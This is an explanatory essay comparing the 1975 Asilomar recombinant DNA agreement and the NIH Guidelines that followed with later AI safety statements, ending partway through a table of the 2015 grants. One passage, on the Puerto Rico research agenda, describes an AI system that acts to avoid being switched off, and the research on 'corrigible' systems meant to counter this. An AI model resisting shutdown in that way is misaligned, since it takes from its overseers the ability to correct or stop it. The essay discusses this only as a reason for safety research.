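# Scientists' consensus statements on AI safety and the model of the 1975 Asilomar conference

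## What was agreed at Asilomar in 1975, and which AI statements are compared with it?

In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in Pacific Grove, California, and agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. For the seven months before the meeting, biologists had observed an agreed moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments, which the conference replaced with precautions. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) based its NIH Guidelines on the agreement and made following them a condition of its funding. Asilomar has since become the standard example of self-governance in science, in which practitioners set the rules for their own field.

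Since 2015, scientists who work on artificial intelligence (AI) have made a similar effort by issuing consensus statements, short texts that a group of experts agrees on and signs in public, about the dangers of their own field. Four of these are often compared with Asilomar: a letter that followed a meeting in Puerto Rico in 2015, the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, a one-sentence statement on extinction risk from 2023, and the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of talks between Chinese and Western scientists that began in 2023. How well the comparison holds depends on what the biologists did, which was narrower and more hurried than the usual accounts suggest.

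### The experiment in Berg's laboratory

DNA is a long chain molecule that stores hereditary instructions in four chemical letters. It has two strands, and the letters pair across them, A with T and C with G. By the early 1970s biologists could cut DNA with restriction enzymes, proteins that recognise a particular short run of letters. Some of these enzymes leave what Baltimore (2022) calls sticky ends. The enzyme EcoRI, for example, cuts the two strands at slightly different places, so each piece ends in a single-stranded tail with the letters AATT. Any two such tails will pair up, whatever organisms they came from, and another enzyme, ligase, seals the join. If one of the pieces is a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own, a bacterium that takes up the enlarged ring will copy the foreign piece too, and so will its descendants.

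Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, studied SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to join SV40 to a plasmid and grow the result in *Escherichia coli*, the most common laboratory bacterium. In June 1971 she described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), Pollack was worried because *E. coli* also lives in the human gut, so a strain carrying the genes of a tumour virus might escape from the laboratory, settle in people and spread.

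Berg saw no real danger at first, according to Yi (2025) in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. He consulted colleagues, found some of them uneasy, and shelved the step. His laboratory did join SV40 to a bacterial plasmid in a test tube that October, but nobody there put the hybrid into a living cell. When someone asked Mertz in 1972 whether she had put her own hybrids into cells, she answered that she had sterilised them instead. Accounts differ on what the laboratory had planned. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* states that Berg never meant to place his hybrids in bacteria. Yi, drawing on a 1977 interview with Mertz, shows that her project was to do exactly that.

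### The letter of July 1974

One laboratory's restraint did not delay the field for long. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, spliced together plasmids carrying antibiotic resistance and grew them in *E. coli*. Their method was simple enough to worry people. Boyer described the work at a conference that June, and the participants voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences for a study committee. The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 17 April 1974.

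The outcome was a letter in *Science* on 26 July 1974, with eleven signatures. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

- Type 1: building plasmids that would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have.
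- Type 2: linking DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

The signers asked colleagues only to "carefully" weigh a further kind of experiment, joining ordinary animal DNA to bacterial plasmids. They also asked the director of the NIH to set up an advisory committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early in 1975. They admitted that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that the delay would mean losing some worthwhile science. Boyer and Cohen, whose own experiments had prompted the request, both signed.

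A biologist reading this could tell whether a planned experiment fell under the halt. Later accounts tend to be less precise; the National Library of Medicine, for example, describes a moratorium on all recombinant DNA research. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, replied with a 16-page memorandum pledging to stop Type 1 experiments he already had under way. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in plasmids, wished that the Americans had been less pompous. *Nature* had left out a word when it printed the text, and its version seemed to ban research he had done for years.

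The National Library of Medicine calls the moratorium "universally observed" and the first in the history of science. It mentions no inspection, so the claim that everyone complied rests on the absence of known breaches. Time's *Doomsday* cites one precedent for such self-policing. In 1939, a handful of physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic data to keep it from the Germans.

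### Four days in February

The international meeting ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, counted 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. Other counts put the number of journalists at 16. Berg settled the invitation list. Most of the guests came from universities and public institutes, with a few from companies such as Merck and General Electric. Yi notes that Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique three months before the meeting, so commercial interests were closer than the guest list implies. Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate this work alone and that the public had to take part. Participants never formally discussed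 the letter at the meeting.

For three days the programme was much like that of any scientific congress. Dworkin (1978), one of the four lawyers present, recalls in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* that the chairs ignored questions about policy or ruled them out of order. Working groups presented draft rules, and participants grew irritable. On the Tuesday James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, called for an end to the moratorium without the detailed restrictions that one group had proposed. Maxine Singer, an organiser, asked him what had changed in six months. Sydney Brenner, a British organiser, asked whether anyone in the room believed that the work carried no hazard. The meeting found a way forward in a session he then led on breeding bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Several participants stayed up that night designing one.

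The lawyers spoke on Wednesday evening. Daniel Singer told the scientists that the public paid for their research and would want a say in it. Alexander Capron said that some regulation was necessary and might restrict them. Dworkin explained that they might be liable if their work injured anyone, and suggested that the US secretary of labor might have the final word on laboratory safety. This was elementary to a lawyer, but it shocked the scientists. Dworkin advised them to err on the side of overregulating themselves if they wanted to keep outsiders away.

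According to Dworkin, the drafters told him the next morning that the session had a major effect on their text. His account should be treated with some caution because it concerns his own talk. But Fredrickson, who used the tape recordings of the conference, also concluded that the evening made the scientists more determined to unite and produce something definite. Fear of lawsuits and legislation thus contributed to the result, alongside conscience.

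The organisers wrote through most of the night and handed out a provisional statement at 8.30 on the Thursday morning, with a deadline of noon. Berg hoped to avoid formal votes, but Brenner forced one on the proposition that the pause was over and work should proceed with appropriate safeguards. An overwhelming majority raised their hands in favour. Participants approved the rest piece by piece, with amendments from the floor coming too fast for people to write down. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, complained that the organisers were railroading the group, and Cohen said he could not support wording he had not seen. In the final show of hands, four or five people voted against the statement, including Lederberg, Watson and Cohen.

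After the meeting, the organisers redrafted the text, taking in written comments that had arrived since, and the Academy approved the new version on 20 May. The organisers cut a section that the participants had not discussed and that suited mainly American institutions, and attached an outline of possible ways to monitor compliance. The participants therefore adopted a provisional text and a set of principles, while five people wrote the document that journals printed in June.

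### Containment to match the risk

The central idea of *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) is that every experiment should include containment in its design, and that the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Containment includes physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and air locks, and biological barriers, meaning weakened host organisms that cannot spread outside the laboratory. The organisers put more weight on the biological barriers.

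The Asilomar statement set out four levels of risk, each with its own precautions. Minimal-risk experiments required only ordinary good practice, which meant wearing laboratory coats and not eating, drinking or smoking at the bench. Low risk added a ban on pipetting by mouth, which was then common. Moderate risk required gloves, weakened host organisms, and lower air pressure than the surroundings so that air flowed inwards. High risk required air locks, a shower on every exit, treatment of exhaust air and waste, and hosts that had passed rigorous tests.

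The organisers then assigned experiments to levels. Joining DNA from bacteria that naturally swap genes counted as minimal risk. DNA from cold-blooded animals generally needed low-risk containment with the safest host available. DNA from mammals and birds, especially primates, needed moderate-risk containment and a weakened host because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people.

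Some experiments stayed off limits: cloning DNA from highly dangerous disease organisms, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of any culture whose recombinant DNA could make a harmful product. Cloning toxin genes had already been ruled out under the 1974 letter. Work with animal viruses, all of it deferred under that letter, could now go ahead at the moderate level, and so could some work on antibiotic resistance. However, much of the newly permitted work depended on weakened hosts, many of which did not exist yet and which the organisers could only promise for the near future.

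Nobody at Asilomar knew how large the risks were. Berg and colleagues wrote that estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first" and that the containment levels should move up or down as evidence came in. The scheme let people who disagreed about the danger agree on a procedure. I doubt that a ranking of the hazards alone could have won the participants' approval by noon.

### The AI statements

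AI researchers took up the example well before 2015. In February 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, met at Asilomar to discuss the long-term future of AI. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, wrote that they chose the site mainly because it was a fabulous place to reflect, but also for its association with socially responsible science. They added that "the symbolism stops there", because the biologists had met during a moratorium to deal with a sudden advance, whereas progress in AI had been gradual and even somewhat disappointing. Commenting on the 2009 meeting in The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), Berg urged scientists to engage the public before the opposing sides became entrenched.

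The four later statements differ in their signatories and aims. The signatories of some include the heads of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

| Statement | Date | Organiser | Signatories | Request, and to whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rico letter | January 2015 | Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit | AI researchers in universities and companies; safety researchers | To the AI research community: more work on making AI robust and beneficial |
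| Asilomar AI Principles | January 2017 | Future of Life Institute | AI researchers, company leaders, scholars from other fields | To researchers, developers and policymakers: follow 23 principles |
| Statement on extinction risk | May 2023 | Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit | AI scientists, heads of frontier AI developers, other public figures | To no named body: make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority |
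| International Dialogues on AI Safety | From October 2023 | Senior Chinese and Western scientists as conveners | Chinese and Western scientists and policy experts | To governments and developers: coordinate on AI safety across borders |

The Puerto Rico letter does not mention 1975, but one of its signatories, Eric Horvitz, was on the 2009 panel. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, lists him among more than 70 early signatories. Others drew the parallel between Asilomar and AI that year. In June the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, released a 67-page study of Asilomar by the researcher Katja Grace. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), the study was meant to check whether the familiar story of scientists heading off a danger was true, and to learn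 what it might teach people who worry about AI.

The 2017 Principles allude to the 1975 conference through their name and venue. The organisers' own account of the drafting, Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), describes surveys and discussion groups but never mentions the biologists. Critics have taken the comparison further. Blue and Hogan (2024) see the 1975 pattern in the institute's invitation-only conference, which issued guiding principles, and its later call for a temporary pause. They argue that the AI organisers copied the original's faults as well as its form.

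The 2023 statement on extinction risk compares the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and commentators added the comparison with Asilomar. The International Dialogues on AI Safety are unofficial, or "track 2", talks, in which experts from different countries meet without representing their governments. Observers have more often likened them to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons from 1957 onwards. Participants in the Dialogues encouraged this comparison in 2024 when they recalled how scientists and governments had cooperated to avert nuclear catastrophe. It suits them better than Asilomar does, because the scientists at Asilomar could change how they ran their own laboratories, while much of what the Dialogues' participants want depends on governments and companies.

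## How did the 1975 agreement change what laboratories did?

The Asilomar statement had no legal force of its own, but the NIH paid for most American research on recombinant DNA and could attach conditions to its money. The NIH had set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) in October 1974, as Berg's letter had asked. *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan's history for a US bioethics commission, reports that the RAC met as soon as the conference ended. The committee adopted the draft statement as interim rules for federally funded work.

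Permanent rules took another sixteen months. The RAC debated three versions, and a second committee, with added consultants on law, ethics and the environment, heard public witnesses in February 1976. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, issued the NIH Guidelines on 23 June. They kept the principle of matching containment to the estimated risk. But NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976) also required every experiment to promise knowledge or benefits that conventional methods could not readily provide. Containment was to start at the highest level for each class of experiment and be lowered only when the evidence or the methods changed. The Asilomar recommendations would have allowed work under less strict conditions, according to the official abstract, *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. Scientists who had already made clones under the Asilomar rules had to petition the NIH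 if the new guidelines required stricter containment.

According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, Fredrickson insisted on guidelines instead of a law because scientists would accept them more readily and the NIH could revise them faster. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that the agency that funded most of this research should not also regulate it. His objection was reasonable, but combining the two roles gave the NIH its power over laboratories.

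### From the grant application to the bench

The scientist in charge of an experiment trained the staff, supervised their safety practices and reported any failures to the NIH in writing. A local committee at the university, later called a biosafety committee, had to review the planned experiment. The NIH panels that judged grant applications on scientific merit also independently checked the risk classification. The university had to file a Memorandum of Understanding and Agreement with the NIH. The RAC advised on doubtful cases and examined new weakened hosts, which the NIH director had to certify before anyone could use them.

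A laboratory that broke the Guidelines could lose its grants. The Guidelines were not law, but an agency could enforce them on anyone who took federal funds (Congressional Research Service, 1982). At first they applied only to research that the NIH supported. A committee of federal agencies later agreed to require compliance from all federally funded researchers.

Each permitted experiment with *E. coli* needed a physical containment level, from P1 to P4, and a biological one, from EK1 to EK3.

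| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | An ordinary laboratory with open benches and standard good practice |
| P2 | Restricted access during experiments, no pipetting by mouth, a steam steriliser in the building |
| P3 | A laboratory separate from public areas, air flowing inwards, open vessels handled only in safety cabinets |
| P4 | A separate or sealed-off facility with air locks, a shower on every exit, treated exhaust air and sealed cabinets |
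| EK1 | *E. coli* K-12, a standard laboratory strain, with plasmids or viruses unlikely to spread |
| EK2 | A genetically weakened host, plasmid or virus that had passed laboratory tests of its inability to survive outside |
| EK3 | An EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates |

*E. coli* K-12 does not usually settle in a healthy human gut, but Singer (1977) pointed out in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* that it stays alive on its way through, so it might pass a plasmid to the bacteria that live there. The weakened EK2 systems were meant to prevent this. By January 1977, the only EK2 systems the NIH had certified were one weakened strain, χ1776, with either of two plasmids, and one modified virus. Nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system.

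Suppose that a laboratory wanted to clone the rat gene for insulin that month. The classification would have gone as follows.

1. The scientist checked the list of banned experiments. Besides work with dangerous disease organisms and toxin genes, which the Asilomar statement had also ruled out, it covered any release of recombinant organisms into the environment. It also covered giving microbes a drug resistance that they do not acquire naturally, if this could make a medicine useless. Rat insulin was not on the list.
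2. The source of the DNA set the starting level. A "shotgun" experiment, in which the laboratory cuts up all of an animal's DNA and clones the pieces, needed P3 and EK2 for a rat. Most monkey tissue would have needed P4 with EK2, or P3 with an EK3 system that did not exist.
3. Purity could lower the level. If the laboratory first purified the insulin DNA by physical or chemical means, and the DNA contained no harmful genes, it could drop one step, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1.
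4. Once the laboratory had a clone, had characterised it rigorously and had good evidence that it was harmless, work could continue at P2 with EK1.

A laboratory starting work at the P3 and EK2 containment levels needed a room with controlled access and inward airflow, safety cabinets, and staff trained in the hazards and in an emergency plan. If it used a plasmid, it had to choose one of the two certified ones and grow it in χ1776. It could not use a better plasmid until the NIH director had signed the certificate.

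### The uncertified plasmid in San Francisco

A group at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), was competing with teams at Harvard and the City of Hope hospital to clone that gene. William Rutter, who headed the department, later testified that his colleagues had held back their experiments while they waited for the NIH to certify a more advanced plasmid. They most wanted pBR322, which two researchers in Herbert Boyer's laboratory at UCSF had designed.

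In mid-January 1977 the RAC approved pBR322 provisionally, pending more data, but the director had not certified it. Boyer phoned his laboratory from Miami with the news, and a colleague there phoned Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the United States for six months. Ullrich thought approval meant he could begin. Peter Seeburg, who was working on the gene for rat growth hormone, made the same mistake.

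On 1 March an NIH official told Howard Goodman, one of the laboratory's directors, that the plasmid pBR322 was not certified. The next day Ullrich confirmed that he had cloned the insulin gene, the first mammalian gene to be cloned. Cook-Deegan gives two dates for when Ullrich himself learned that pBR322 was not certified, 4 February and 1 March. If the earlier date is right, he finished the experiment knowing that he lacked permission. Rutter discussed the matter with the NIH's deputy director, and on 19 March Ullrich destroyed the bacteria. After another plasmid, pMB9, was certified on 18 April, he used it to clone the gene again. The laboratory announced its success on 23 May and did not mention the first attempt.

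The banned plasmid, pBR322, turned out to be the safer of the two. Test results in May showed that it was among the safest systems available when used in weakened bacteria, and the NIH certified it on 7 July.

Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*, made the breach public on 30 September. Competitors were already suspicious. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists were questioning how the group had worked so fast under the rules when a Harvard team was taking much longer with similar experiments. The Senate held hearings in November, but the university and the NIH took no further action. In a patent case years later, the drug company Eli Lilly argued that the researchers had used the plasmid knowingly, and in 1995 a federal judge cast doubt on the findings of the 1977 inquiries. That ruling was under appeal when Cook-Deegan wrote.

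A laboratory in a close race threw away a historic result and repeated the work with an inferior tool because a certificate was missing. This is good evidence that the rules affected behaviour. The episode also damaged the NIH's claim to be in control, since its office for recombinant DNA was badly understaffed and often passed on decisions by telephone.

### Two more cases, and what they cost

Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School had sat on the committee that developed the Guidelines and openly called the dangers imaginary. In late 1977 the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaigning group, asked the NIH about his experiments, and officials found no memorandum on file for him. *NIH Withholds DNA Research Funds* (1977), a report in the Harvard student newspaper, states that he could still spend his grant, but not on recombinant DNA. The restriction lasted five months. Inquiries then cleared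 his laboratory of any breach of the safety rules, and Cook-Deegan calls the affair a bureaucratic tangle. The NIH was therefore willing to stop a prominent critic's recombinant DNA work over a missing document, but it noticed the omission only after an outside group asked about him.

Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), broke the rules deliberately. In July 1980 he put recombinant DNA into the cells of two patients with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. He had told the Israeli hospital and both patients that he would not use recombinant DNA. A UCLA committee that had been considering a related proposal of his for more than a year rejected it within days of the second treatment.

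Rumours among blood specialists reached the NIH, which wrote to UCLA in September, and the *Los Angeles Times* published the story in October. Cline resigned as head of his department. The penalties that followed appear in a ruling by the US health department's appeals board, Ford, Teitz and Settle (1982), in *GAB Decision 340*:

- The NIH withheld $162,283 in continued funding for one grant.
- Any new study of his on human subjects needed the NIH's approval of a written assurance.
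- Any recombinant DNA project of his that the Guidelines covered needed approval in advance from both the local committee and the NIH.
- The NIH sent its report on the case to every institute that funded him, and to the reviewers of his future applications.

Cline argued that his punishment was too harsh, but the board upheld it. His case is weaker evidence about the Guidelines than the size of the penalty suggests, because he had also broken the rules that protect human subjects, and Cook-Deegan considers that the much more serious offence.

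Cook-Deegan counts only two known violations of the Guidelines, the inadvertent one at UCSF and Cline's. He concludes that most scientists respected the Guidelines, at first because they worried about the hazards and later because they understood that a breach could make the public lose trust in the whole field. The first violation came to light through a journalist and the second through rumours. The NIH's own monitoring found neither, so other, quieter breaches could have gone unnoticed.

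### Companies outside the NIH's reach

Private companies that took no federal money had no grants to lose, but David Baltimore, an organiser of Asilomar, told Katja Grace that everyone in industry obeyed every recommendation of the RAC. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, attributes this to social pressure and strong commercial incentives, and adds that companies had more money for safety than universities did. She concludes that companies followed the rules more rigorously than most academic laboratories.

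The National Library of Medicine says instead that the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies used their regulatory powers to compel the few private laboratories in the field to comply. Both explanations may be true, since a company that hoped to sell a drug would need the regulator's approval anyway. But Baltimore had helped to create the system he was praising, and neither account cites inspection records. Officials at the time were unwilling to rely on goodwill. The government drafted a bill that would have required every laboratory to register its projects before starting them, regardless of who paid for them. *Letter from Norman J. Latker to Holders of HEW Institutional Patent Agreements* described the bill as precedent-setting.

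### Cambridge and Congress

Local politicians regulated the research without waiting for the federal government. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, held contentious hearings and imposed its own moratorium, which it lifted early in 1977. The city also created a biohazards committee, made up mostly of non-scientists, which visited laboratories and reviewed the containment for every proposed experiment. Several other local governments passed similar measures.

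Congress passed none of the bills proposed to regulate recombinant DNA research, although a national law had seemed certain. In March 1977, when protesters sang "We shall not be cloned" at a public meeting held by the National Academy of Sciences, the argument was about what the law would contain. Cook-Deegan counts sixteen bills, while the National Library of Medicine counts at least twelve between 1976 and 1979. Fredrickson's staff drafted the first and mildest, which would have overridden local rules for a limited time, but more ambitious proposals soon displaced it.

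The bills failed for several reasons. Members of Congress disagreed about whether to trust scientists, impose penalties or leave the matter to local authorities. Biologists showed that bacteria exchange genes in nature, and most came to think an accidental disaster very unlikely. The cloning of insulin drew attention to the benefits. Harlyn Halvorson, a former president of the American Society for Microbiology, led a lobbying campaign against legislation. Paul Berg told Grace that people lost interest in a ban because of the prospect of commercial products.

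Ullrich destroyed his clones in the same month as the Academy's meeting, and almost nobody outside the laboratory knew. Cook-Deegan thinks that news of the breach that spring might have led to a stricter law, because the case against legislation depended on trusting scientists to regulate themselves.

### Adoption abroad and the relaxation of the rules

On the day the Guidelines appeared, the NIH (1976) said it expected other laboratories in the United States and abroad to adopt them. Canada and several western European countries agreed to follow them. The NIH had no grants to withhold from most foreign scientists, but it thought they would probably cooperate, and it gave this as one reason for publishing the Guidelines before it had finished the environmental review that US law required.

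The rules began to loosen within three years. A revised version, published in December 1978 and in effect from January 1979, relaxed the containment requirements for experiments with *E. coli*, after work under the first version had produced no harmful effects. It also gave the researchers' own institutions much of the responsibility for interpreting and enforcing the rules. In the same period the government added lay members to the RAC, including a former congressman as chairman. Fredrickson feared that they would struggle with the science, but later decided that their presence had reduced political tension.

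The NIH amended the rules four more times by the end of 1980. By 2015, according to Grace, the rules placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research. The RAC had meanwhile turned to reviewing gene therapy in humans. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) set out a plan to abolish the committee, but after opposition the agency kept a smaller one.

The rules had loosened in response to the evidence, as the scientists at Asilomar had asked. Rules set by statute could have loosened this way only if Congress had made the statute flexible or had repeatedly amended it.

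### Did it matter, if the danger was small?

Grace's study is the most direct attempt to judge whether the whole effort succeeded. MIRI published it with four interviews, two of them with Berg and Baltimore. Grace began from six features that made work on AI risk look unpromising:

- The danger was unlike earlier ones.
- Few respected scientists worried about it.
- Predicting it took complicated reasoning.
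- The remedies would be useless if the danger proved unreal.
- There was little chance to learn from trial and error.
- People were acting fifteen years or more in advance.

She wanted to know whether Asilomar had worked despite similar handicaps. She found four of the six fairly similar, though recombinant DNA was less novel than AI, and the improvements in laboratory safety were worth having anyway. The other two did not match. Leading biologists had run the effort themselves, whereas AI researchers rarely led work on AI risk in 2015. The biologists were also dealing with experiments they could already do, and Baltimore told her that the participants had spent little time on dangers more than five years off.

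Grace concludes that the biologists achieved their immediate aims, because the moratorium held, the conference produced rules, and laboratories followed them. But they did not avert a disaster, because the dangers they feared appear to have been almost non-existent. She leaves open whether the precautions would have coped with a real danger. If organisms escaped about once a month and better containment halved the risk, she suggests, this would halve the harm from a germ that caused stomach aches, but would delay one that destroyed civilisation by only a month. The weakened bacteria also proved hardier than their designers had believed.

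Sceptics can go further and argue that the process mainly protected scientists from legislation, and there is plenty of evidence for this. Grace finds that both participants and critics describe avoiding outside control as a large motive. Fredrickson used the threat of a harsher law to make researchers comply.

However, scientists can act from self-interest and still change what they do. The Guidelines came into force before most of the bills appeared, and laboratories changed their rooms, host organisms and timetables to comply. The rules also had wider benefits, since many newcomers to the field had no training in handling microbes and now had to learn.

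It is also unfair to judge a precaution only by its outcome. The biologists had called the danger possible but unproven, and Grace found no strong argument available in 1975 that should have settled the question. She also found no agreement among scientists today about whether the biologists should have known better.

The small size of the danger limits what the case can prove. The rules became lighter as the rewards for breaking them grew, so nobody had to obey a burdensome rule for long. Cook-Deegan suspects that scientists would have broken heavier or less credible rules more often. Asilomar is good evidence that researchers will accept some months of delay and a fair amount of inconvenience, but it provides little evidence about whether they would permanently give up a promising line of research.

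### Four tests of influence

The events after 1975 suggest four questions to ask of any statement by scientists that is supposed to have changed conduct.

- Did it give a specific instruction? The Asilomar statement sorted experiments by the source of their DNA, and the NIH could turn this into a rule telling a laboratory with rat DNA which room and which bacteria to use. A general appeal for caution would not have told Ullrich to stop.
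- Could someone enforce it? The NIH could withhold money, as it did from Thomas and Cline. It had much less power over companies, and the evidence about their conduct is correspondingly thinner.
- Could anyone see whether people complied? The Guidelines required paperwork and asked scientists to describe their containment when they published. Even so, it took rivals, campaigners and reporters to bring the known cases to light, so compliance was only partly visible.
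- Would people have behaved differently without it? This is the hardest to answer, because nobody can observe the alternative. The second cloning of the insulin gene comes close, since the laboratory had no scientific reason to repeat the work. For the conference itself the answer is less clear. The NIH had set up the RAC four months before anyone arrived at Asilomar and might well have written rules anyway. But it had done so at the biologists' own request.

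## What came of the 2015 Puerto Rico meeting?

Almost forty years after the biologists met at Asilomar, the Future of Life Institute held its first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. It had 79 participants, about half as many as in 1975. According to the institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the institute, paid for the whole event.

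Companies played a much larger part in this meeting than they had at Asilomar. The organising committee included all three founders of DeepMind, the London AI company that Google had bought a year earlier, according to the programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Peter Norvig of Google and academics such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley also served on it. The guests included Elon Musk, Google's chief lawyer and Ilya Sutskever, then a researcher at Google. Philosophers, economists and lawyers also attended, along with people from MIRI and from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which worked on similar questions.

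The organisers kept the press out, whereas the organisers in 1975 had let journalists in. They also promised that nobody would share a participant's statements without permission. Both rules were meant to encourage candour, but they make the meeting hard to study. The organisers released the programme and many of the slides but not the discussions, so nobody outside the meeting can check whether it changed any sceptic's mind.

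The sessions covered four subjects:

- how to gain the economic benefits of AI without harming workers
- when and how researchers might build AI as capable as a human
- whether an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI system rapidly improves itself far beyond human ability, was science or fiction
- how the law should treat autonomous systems, including who pays when a self-driving car kills someone

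The speakers in the session on the intelligence explosion included Musk, Tallinn, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the 2009 panel at Asilomar.

### The letter and the research agenda

The open letter appeared on 11 January. Its signatories wrote that AI was progressing steadily and could bring huge benefits, perhaps an end to disease and poverty. They recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", by which they meant that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They mentioned "potential pitfalls" but not extinction or superintelligence.

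Almost anyone in the field could agree with that. The letter had just over 70 signatures when it was first released. A week later it had more than 4,000, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call*, and by the end of the year more than 8,600. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the web page that carries the letter, now shows 11,251. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who pioneered modern neural networks, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

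An attached paper, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), divided the research into a short-term agenda, which included economics, law and ethics, and a long-term one for systems that might surpass people at most mental tasks. The technical work in both agendas fell into the same four areas.

| Area | Question | Short-term example | Long-term example |
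|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does the system meet its formal requirements? | Proofs about the software in a self-driving car | Proofs about systems that repeatedly modify themselves |
| Validity | Could it meet them and still behave badly? | Better ways of stating what a system should do | Systems that learn human values by observing people |
| Security | Can outsiders manipulate it? | Software with fewer exploitable flaws | "Containers" for systems that might behave dangerously |
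| Control | Can people correct it once it is running? | Handing control from an automated car to its driver | Systems that do not resist a shutdown |

Verification and validity are easy to confuse. A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even if the theorem is true, the system can do harm, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong requirement. The paper's example is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. The designers should have asked for a clean floor. A proof cannot detect this kind of mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check ψ against.

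The long-term problem of control arises because a system that chooses the best actions for completing a task has a reason to avoid anything that would stop it, including a person who wants to switch it off. Russell and colleagues called for work on "corrigible" systems, which lack this tendency.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" argued that a more than negligible chance of AI surpassing humans at most cognitive tasks was enough to justify the research, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. It did not argue that such systems were likely to arrive soon, and it quoted the 2009 panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion. A researcher could therefore support the agenda while thinking the more dramatic scenarios improbable.

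Signing did not require anyone to stop doing anything. The paper suggested that scholars judge AI policies partly by whether anyone could enforce them and verify compliance, but it proposed no policies itself. It raised the question of whether a ban on autonomous weapons could be precise and enforceable, but took no side. Robert Atkinson, president of the think tank ITIF, still objected, writing of "Luddite-induced paranoia". Russell and Tegmark (2015) replied in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* that he had misread researchers who were trying to make AI beneficial.

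### Where Musk's money went

On 15 January Musk announced a gift of $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. He gave the signatures on the letter as his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He was already interested in the subject, since he had spoken at the meeting, but the letter may have persuaded him that serious researchers would use the money.

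The Future of Life Institute opened the first round of grants to universities and nonprofits. The call for proposals, reproduced in the institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, excluded work aimed only at making AI more capable. Nearly 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million. After two rounds of expert review, the institute announced 37 awards on 1 July.

Musk's contribution to this round was capped at $6 million. Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker, added $1,186,000 because it thought that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded, as it explained in Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). The institute has put the total at $7.1 million in one place and $6.5 million in another; the individual awards it recommended add up to about $6.7 million. These seven show the range:

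| Recipient | Subject | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | A research centre on AI policy, shared with Cambridge | $1,500,000 |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | Aligning AI with human values | $342,727 |
| Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | Keeping superintelligent systems in line with human interests | $250,000 |
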